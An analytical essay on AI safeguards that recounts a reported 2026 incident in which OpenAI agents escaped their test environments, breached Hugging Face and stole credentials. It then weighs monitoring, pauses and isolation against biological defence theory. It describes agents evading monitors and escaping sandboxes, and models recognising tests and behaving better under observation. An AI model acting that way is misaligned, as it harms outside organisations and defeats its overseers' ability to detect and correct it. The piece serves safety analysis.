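Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI then linked the attack to its models, partly because Hugging Face confirmed which credentials the attacker had taken. If Hugging Face had not detected the attack, OpenAI might have taken longer than nine days.

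OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company developed the system after it knew what to look for. An alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it. In June they didn't, and the evaluation continued unless someone decided to stop it. The new rule that staff must pause the work unless they can show that a serious alarm is false may therefore matter more than the new detector.

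The attack also shows how much damage an hour's delay might allow. On 11 July, the agents posted credentials from Hugging Face's production systems to their message board 26 minutes after they first obtained confidential data. They downloaded its source code almost two days later. A response an hour after the first intrusion would have been too late to protect those credentials but early enough to prevent most of what followed. On 19 July, agents targeted OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, between the alert and the start of the shutdown.

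Outside scrutiny of the early warnings is limited. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the part of the incident from 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the alerts of 27 June and 5 July and the company's response from 19 July onwards. The account of those decisions comes from OpenAI itself, though it is unflattering. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises it as a failure to notice or act on several signs that the models were escaping their test environments.

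The delays in the table probably make detection look better than it is, because they cover only incidents that someone eventually found. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Many of those cases may have been minor, but the number suggests that OpenAI's monitoring missed much of this activity at the time or nobody acted on it.

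### Pauses

A pause stops the immediate danger and gives the developer time to repair its safeguards. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most capable models could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then decided case by case which other work could resume. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype that had led the attack.

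Lifting these restrictions took much longer than imposing them. A significant amount of work with Astra was still paused on 18 August, and OpenAI was holding back some smaller experiments in September. The company says the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It gives no figure, and part of the delay came from building protections that OpenAI might have needed anyway.

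The September pause, which began after a research model exploited a configuration error, was shorter. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that training resumed after 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from the research systems.

The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet. So the defences that OpenAI had strengthened after July still had serious gaps in September. OpenAI says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that they could exploit with more effort.

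The company responded much faster to September's incident than to July's. Better monitoring may explain the difference, but the company may also have been more alert after a public embarrassment. We can't tell from one incident how much each contributed, or whether staff would react as quickly after a long period of false alarms.

### From switched on to always on

OpenAI has responded to these incidents partly by making temporary safeguards permanent. Before July, its monitoring of models' reasoning concentrated on internal coding agents and on training runs that it considered especially risky. Its stated aim is now to monitor every workload in which a model is connected to tools. It has moved towards this in stages:

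| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI monitored or required its staff to monitor |
|---|---|
| 7 August | All uses of Astra as an agent, including training and evaluation |
| 18 August | All reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 3 September | All use of Astra with tools by customers |
| 18 November | Most internal and external use of its most capable models, including all internal deployments with tools |

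The last entry comes from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Because the monitoring covers only "most" uses, a risk signal in the others may go unnoticed. The monitor still works in stages, and only the first check is always on. With the change, the later, more resource-intensive stages can start wherever that check runs.

Isolation has become stricter too. Many research tasks used to have some access to outside software or websites, which OpenAI controlled with filters. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for training and evaluation, and the company now says that the only responsible way to train its most capable models is without live internet access. Training offline protects against agents that no monitor has flagged, but it is less like the work that customers will give the model, much of which involves the internet.

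A developer can also require evidence of safety before work continues, instead of waiting for evidence of danger. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable, like those used in the aviation and nuclear industries. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and accepts that AI developers can't yet match the rigour of those industries.

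By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before release to customers. These reviews don't need an alarm to trigger them, but they can still fail if reviewers rely on tests that miss the problem, as OpenAI's tests did for its long-running model.

Always-on monitoring also has weaknesses that an agent could exploit. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several flaws they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a trial review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

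## What do the biological tradeoffs imply for AI safeguards, and where does the comparison fail?

Several writers have compared AI safety with biological defences, mostly to borrow designs. Few have asked how much a developer should give up for a safeguard or when to leave it off.

Baldi and Segerie, in *The Parallels Between Natural and Artificial Intelligence Safety*, compare AI safety with the ways nature and society keep human intelligence from doing harm, including innate empathy, parents, moral rules, laws and police. They match each with a measure for AI, such as parental guidance with training on human feedback, and prison with confining a dangerous system. They also mention tripwires that shut down an AI if it goes outside set limits. They mainly argue that people rely on many layers of protection and that AI developers should too. They don't discuss immune systems or what the layers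 cost.

Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, uses the immune system as an analogy. He wants the United States to build "defensive AI" that learns what normal activity looks like, for example in a power grid or a DNA-synthesis laboratory, and responds to anything unusual. In biological terms, detection is always on, and the response switches on when something unusual is detected. He doesn't estimate how often this system would halt legitimate work.

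Other papers map parts of the immune system onto parts of an AI system in more detail. In *Towards Integrated Alignment*, Reis and La Cava (2025) draw a dozen design principles from immunology and computer security, but warn that any such analogy has limits. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, compares the control circuits of genes with those of AI agents. *Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) matches tiers of immunity to layers of security software.

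*Challenges in cybersecurity* (Schrom, Kinzig and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to a theory of costs. It argues that the cost of a defence should be proportional to the risk. Natural selection achieves this imperfectly in immune systems, while security teams have to forecast the risk. But the paper is about computer security in general, and it cites the bacterial experiment by Westra and colleagues only to show that simple organisms can have effective defences.

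Nobody seems to have applied the theory of inducible defence to AI safeguards, so the three inferences below are new. They rest on analogy and arithmetic, not on experiments with AI systems.

### Concentrate costly protection where the stakes are highest

Optimal defence theory predicts that a plant will most strongly defend the parts that are most valuable and most likely to be attacked. A developer could likewise reserve its most expensive safeguards for the few actions that could do the most harm, such as changing a bank's payment system or the code that trains the next model. A specially vetted model might carry out these actions, or several independent reviewers might check them.

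Protecting only the actions that need it would partly answer the objection that expensive safeguards drive customers to a rival. If protection makes an action cost 100 times as much, and one action in 1,000 needs it, a thousand actions cost 999 + 100 = 1,099 units instead of 1,000, an increase of about 10%.

However, that figure assumes the developer can identify the dangerous actions perfectly. If a classifier catches all of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, then out of 100,000 actions, 100 dangerous and 999 harmless ones get the costly treatment. Each adds 99 units, so the total cost rises by about 109%, mostly because of the harmless actions.

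| Harmless actions flagged | Actions that get the costly treatment | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10% | 10% |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 0.20% | 20% |
| 1% | 1.10% | 109% |
| 5% | 5.10% | 504% |

This kind of protection remains practical only if the false alarm rate is about as low as the share of actions that are dangerous.

A plant doesn't have this problem because its fruits are physically distinct from its leaves, so it needs no classifier to tell them apart. Developers can get some of the same advantage by requiring an agent to request special permission for each dangerous action and applying the burdensome safeguard at that point. Similarly, a company that lets only two employees make payments doesn't have to inspect everyone else's work for attempted payments.

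The inference is therefore strongest for actions that need a distinct permission. It is weaker when a developer has to recognise danger from the content of a request, or when an agent can do serious harm through steps that each look routine.

### Run low-cost checks on everything and escalate by cost

Ragweed seems to switch on its less demanding defences after light damage and its more demanding ones only after heavier damage. AI developers already use a similar arrangement, and the example above shows why it can save so much.

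Suppose an intermediate check uses five times the resources of an ordinary action and clears 99% of the false alarms, which is close to the share of requests that the second stage of Anthropic's classifiers cleared. For 100,000 actions, the intermediate check uses about 5,500 units. It leaves 100 dangerous actions and 10 harmless ones for the full treatment, which uses another 10,900. Total resource use rises by about 16%, compared with 109% without the intermediate check.

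This saving means missing more dangerous actions, because an action now gets the full treatment only if both checks flag it. If each check misses 5% of dangerous actions and their errors are independent, the two together miss nearly 10%. The developer can offset this by making the first check more sensitive, since its false alarms now trigger only a second check that uses fairly few resources.

A developer could instead escalate when either check raises an alarm, which would reduce misses but increase false alarms. Under either rule, a second check adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Banu accounts for such correlated errors in his mathematical analysis of agents whose actions need a second approval.

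Adding one defence can make another less effective. Schrom and colleagues note that requiring a second proof of identity may make people less careful about their passwords, and that a barrier such as skin can delay detection by the defences behind it. A team that relies on an automated monitor might pay less attention to warnings from its own members.

A first check that is too sensitive also causes problems if it automatically triggers a disruptive response. *Analyzing Advanced AI Systems Against Definitions of Life and Consciousness* (2025) describes a filter meant to protect an AI from sabotaged training data. When its threshold was too strict, it quarantined nearly everything, which can deprive the AI of examples it needs. The paper compares this to an autoimmune disorder.

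Vertebrates reduce this risk by destroying new T cells that bind too strongly to the body's own molecules. Reis and La Cava suggest restraining oversensitive AI detectors as well. Developers can do this by running a detector on a large sample of ordinary work before allowing it to stop anything, as Anthropic did with its probe.

### Keep protection on when harm spreads quickly or can't be undone

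In the earlier example with an imperfect detector, a missed attack cost 500 units and the break-even attack probability was about 12%. Suppose a missed attack costs 50,000 units instead, and everything else stays the same. The average cost of the switched-on defence becomes

1 + 0.4(1 − *p*) + 47.5*p* + 2,500*p* = 1.4 + 2,547.1*p*,

where *p* is the probability of an attack in each period. The always-on defence still costs 10 units, so the break-even falls to 8.6/2,547.1, or about 0.34%. A safeguard that seems wasteful against an ordinary attack can be worth keeping on against a catastrophic one, even if the catastrophic attack is very unlikely.

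This result depends on how often the always-on defence itself fails:

| Loss from a missed attack | Break-even if the always-on defence never fails | If it fails against 1% of attacks | If it fails against 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 12% | 13% | 18% |
| 5,000 | 2.9% | 3.5% | 18% |
| 50,000 | 0.34% | 0.42% | 18% |

The last column stays at 18% however large the loss, because in that case the always-on defence fails as often as the detector misses attacks. An always-on classifier that is as easy to fool as the alarm it replaces would therefore add overhead without removing the danger.

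Using both kinds of defence can help even when neither is reliable enough alone. If each misses 5% of attacks and their failures are independent, one attack in 400 gets past both. When a missed attack causes a loss of 50,000 units, using both gives a lower expected total loss than the switched-on defence alone once the attack probability exceeds about 0.4%. Reis and La Cava also recommend combining methods that work in different ways, such as examining a model's outputs and its internal activity.

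The speed of an attack matters for the same reason as in the biological models. OpenAI allows up to an hour to raise and assess a serious alarm. Harm that doubles every day grows by 3% in that hour, while harm that doubles every ten minutes becomes 64 times as large. Schrom and colleagues point out that a biological virus needs at least several hours to travel halfway round the world, while malicious software can do it almost instantly.

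Some harms also can't be repaired by a late response. Nobody can reliably withdraw weapon-making instructions that have spread online in the way a company can replace a stolen password. The case for always-on defences is clearest for measures that don't have to detect anything, such as offline training and limited permissions. *Agent-Native Immune System* calls such measures "barrier immunity", by analogy with skin, and has them act before the agent considers certain operations.

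### Where the comparison fails

AI differs from biology in ways that affect each inference differently:

| Difference | Concentrating protection | Escalating by cost | Keeping protection on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe may happen only once | Weaker, because mistakes about where to put protection may be permanent | Weaker, because a developer can't tune it by trial and error | Stronger |
| Other people bear part of the loss | Unchanged, if the developer counts everyone's losses | Order unchanged, but weaker signals should trigger escalation | Stronger, but developers have less reason to do it |
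| The guarded system may be the attacker | Weaker, if tests decide what needs protection | Weaker | Stronger for barriers, not for detectors |
| Copies of an AI are identical | Unchanged | Weaker, if one trick defeats every check | Stronger for barriers, weaker for a single shared detector |
| Designers can foresee threats and lower costs | Easier to do, but less necessary as costs fall | Stronger | Stronger |

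#### A catastrophe may happen only once

Natural selection acts on many lineages, so a strategy can spread even if it sometimes destroys a few of them. Suppose 1,000 lineages use a defence that carries a 1% risk of extinction in each generation. After 100 generations, about 366 would remain, and to a biologist who studied them the defence would seem to have worked. A single civilisation that took the same risk 100 times would have a 63% chance of dying out.

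This problem can also be hard to see in the models. In the one by Mayer and colleagues, an infection can remove nearly all of a lineage's offspring in one generation, but never all of them. The model is therefore of little use for assessing losses that end the process altogether.

A developer can't learn the probability of such a loss by waiting for it. To be 95% confident from experience alone that the chance is below 0.34% per period, the developer would need nearly 900 periods without a catastrophe. If each period is a month, that is more than 70 years, and the systems would be very different by then.

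But most AI failures, such as wrongful refusals, abandoned tasks and small leaks, happen often enough for a developer to count them and adjust its thresholds. The averages in the biological models are therefore a reasonable guide for these failures.

#### Other people bear part of the loss

When a caterpillar eats a tobacco plant, the plant itself loses the seeds, but an AI developer bears only part of the loss when someone misuses its system. Suppose a missed attack does 50,000 units of harm, and only 500 of them fall on the developer. The break-even attack probability is 12% if we count only the developer's losses, and 0.34% if we count everyone's. At any probability between the two, the developer would save money by switching the safeguard off, even though everyone together would be better off if it stayed on.

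Biology has a milder form of this problem. A host that resists infection also protects its neighbours, but selection does not favour resistance for the benefit it brings to unrelated ones. Evolved defences are therefore not a good guide to how much protection would be best for a whole population. Schrom and colleagues describe the same problem in computer security, where one copy of anti-phishing software can protect a whole office, so some people wait for others to buy it.

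Biologists can also, at least in principle, measure every drawback of a defence by its effect on fitness. AI developers have no common unit for computation, refused questions, delays and deaths. Schrom and colleagues note that evolution doesn't select for a host's comfort, whereas computer systems have to keep their users comfortable as well as safe. A break-even calculation for AI therefore depends on how much weight someone gives each kind of harm, and people who disagree about the weights will get different thresholds.

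#### The guarded system may be the attacker

The models of always-on and switched-on defence cover defence against parasites and herbivores, which come from outside, but an AI safeguard may have to restrain the system it is part of. The nearest biological parallel is cancer, in which an animal's own cells escape its controls, but none of the models covers it.

An AI model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call "evaluation awareness", and behave better than it would in ordinary use. Parasites adapt to a host's detector over generations, whereas a model could notice a test within a single conversation.

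*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examined how well models can tell tests from real use. On ordinary coding tasks, the simulations were realistic enough that the best model identified the test only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the models could still tell real use from scenarios designed to tempt them into sabotaging safety research.

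The researchers found no sabotage by any of four models, but they say they might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident of escaping notice. They also say the most important tests are the hardest to disguise, because many of the risks they study arise in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in practice, which gives a model good reason to suspect a test.

Developers often measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions being tested in its reasoning or answers, but this count can mislead. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's comparison of two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0%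 for Opus 4.5.

Asking a model afterwards doesn't show whether it recognised the test at the time, because the question itself may prompt the suspicion. But a model that mentions being tested less often doesn't necessarily recognise fewer tests. Anthropic says that its later model Mythos 5 also recognises tests at significant rates and doesn't always say so.

Researchers have tried to detect this recognition in models' internal activity instead. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found some internal distinction between test and ordinary prompts in all six open-weight models they studied. But the strength of this signal barely predicted whether a model's answer mentioned a test, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness.

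In a more direct check, Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. None of the three kinds of method they tried reliably predicted the sign from the model's internal activity.

However, the sign is an imperfect measure of recognition. In one version of the experiment, the model added it to 99.7% of answers on a general-knowledge exam, but to 5% of answers to a set of harmful requests and 14.8% of those in ordinary conversations. It apparently responded mostly to exam-style questions, so the experiment is weaker evidence about tests of dangerous behaviour. The researchers also developed the detection methods on the original model, so the methods may work less well on the retrained one.

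Recognising a test matters only if it changes what a model does, and the evidence on this is mixed. Donnelly and colleagues cite a September 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which suppressing such thoughts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes made it more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. But other work that Donnelly and colleagues cite found at most small effects on open-weight reasoning models.

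Tests can understate how often a model misbehaves if it recognises them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of cases but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 45.5% of tests, the measured rate will be about 1.1%, a little over half the true rate. If it recognises 99%, the measured rate will be 0.02%, one hundredth of the true rate, which could make the tests almost worthless.

Developers and evaluators have begun to take this into account. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should also consider its findings on evaluation awareness. According to Forkast, a trade publication, Apollo Research found such awareness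 in 41.1% of Astra samples when the model reasoned at length.

These findings make test results and a model's stated reasoning less reliable grounds for deciding whether to apply a stronger safeguard. Astra could sometimes evade monitoring of its reasoning when told to, though OpenAI has seen no evidence that it hides one train of thought inside another. Cutting off a model's internet access works whether or not the model recognises a test, but only if the barrier holds, and OpenAI's failed in September 2026.

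#### Copies of an AI are identical

Baldi and Segerie observe that AI systems, unlike brains, can multiply quickly as exact copies. Exact copies also share the same weaknesses. People differ in the genes that help their immune systems recognise parasites, so a parasite that evades one person's defences may not evade another's. But a request that gets past one copy of a model and its classifier will probably get past the others.

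Adding more copies of the same check therefore doesn't help, but developers could vary their checks. Schrom and colleagues note that most computers already place programs at random locations in memory so that an attacker can't rely on finding something in the same place each time. A developer could similarly choose at random which of several classifiers examines a request, although an attacker who can try repeatedly would eventually get the weakest one.

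Identical copies are also easier to repair. A developer that finds a flaw can fix it in every copy it runs with a single update, whereas a helpful mutation takes many generations to spread. The developer can't update copies of open-weight models that other people have already downloaded.

#### Designers can foresee threats and lower costs

Unlike a bacterium that relies on CRISPR, a developer can prepare for an attack that has never happened, so always-on safeguards can protect against threats for which no defence would have evolved. Schrom and colleagues add that engineers can make large changes at once, while natural selection has to proceed through small ones.

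Designers can also reduce costs, as Anthropic did with its staged classifiers. In the example where a missed attack costs 500 units, reducing the always-on cost from 10 units to 2 would lower the break-even point from 12% to below 1%. Standby and false alarms cost the switched-on defence 1.4 units, so if the always-on cost fell below that, the always-on defence would be cheaper even if no attack ever came.

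If costs fall this far, developers have less reason to concentrate protection on a few actions, because they can protect them all. Checking in stages remains useful as long as some checks cost much more than others. The costs of defence in organisms are therefore a poor guide to how much AI safeguards have to cost.

Engineers don't always use this advantage. Schrom and colleagues argue that software often develops by tinkering, because replacing a working system is expensive and new parts have to fit the old ones. Companies also tend to cut security spending after a quiet period. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, invested significantly in security only after a 2017 breach exposed information about 147 million people.
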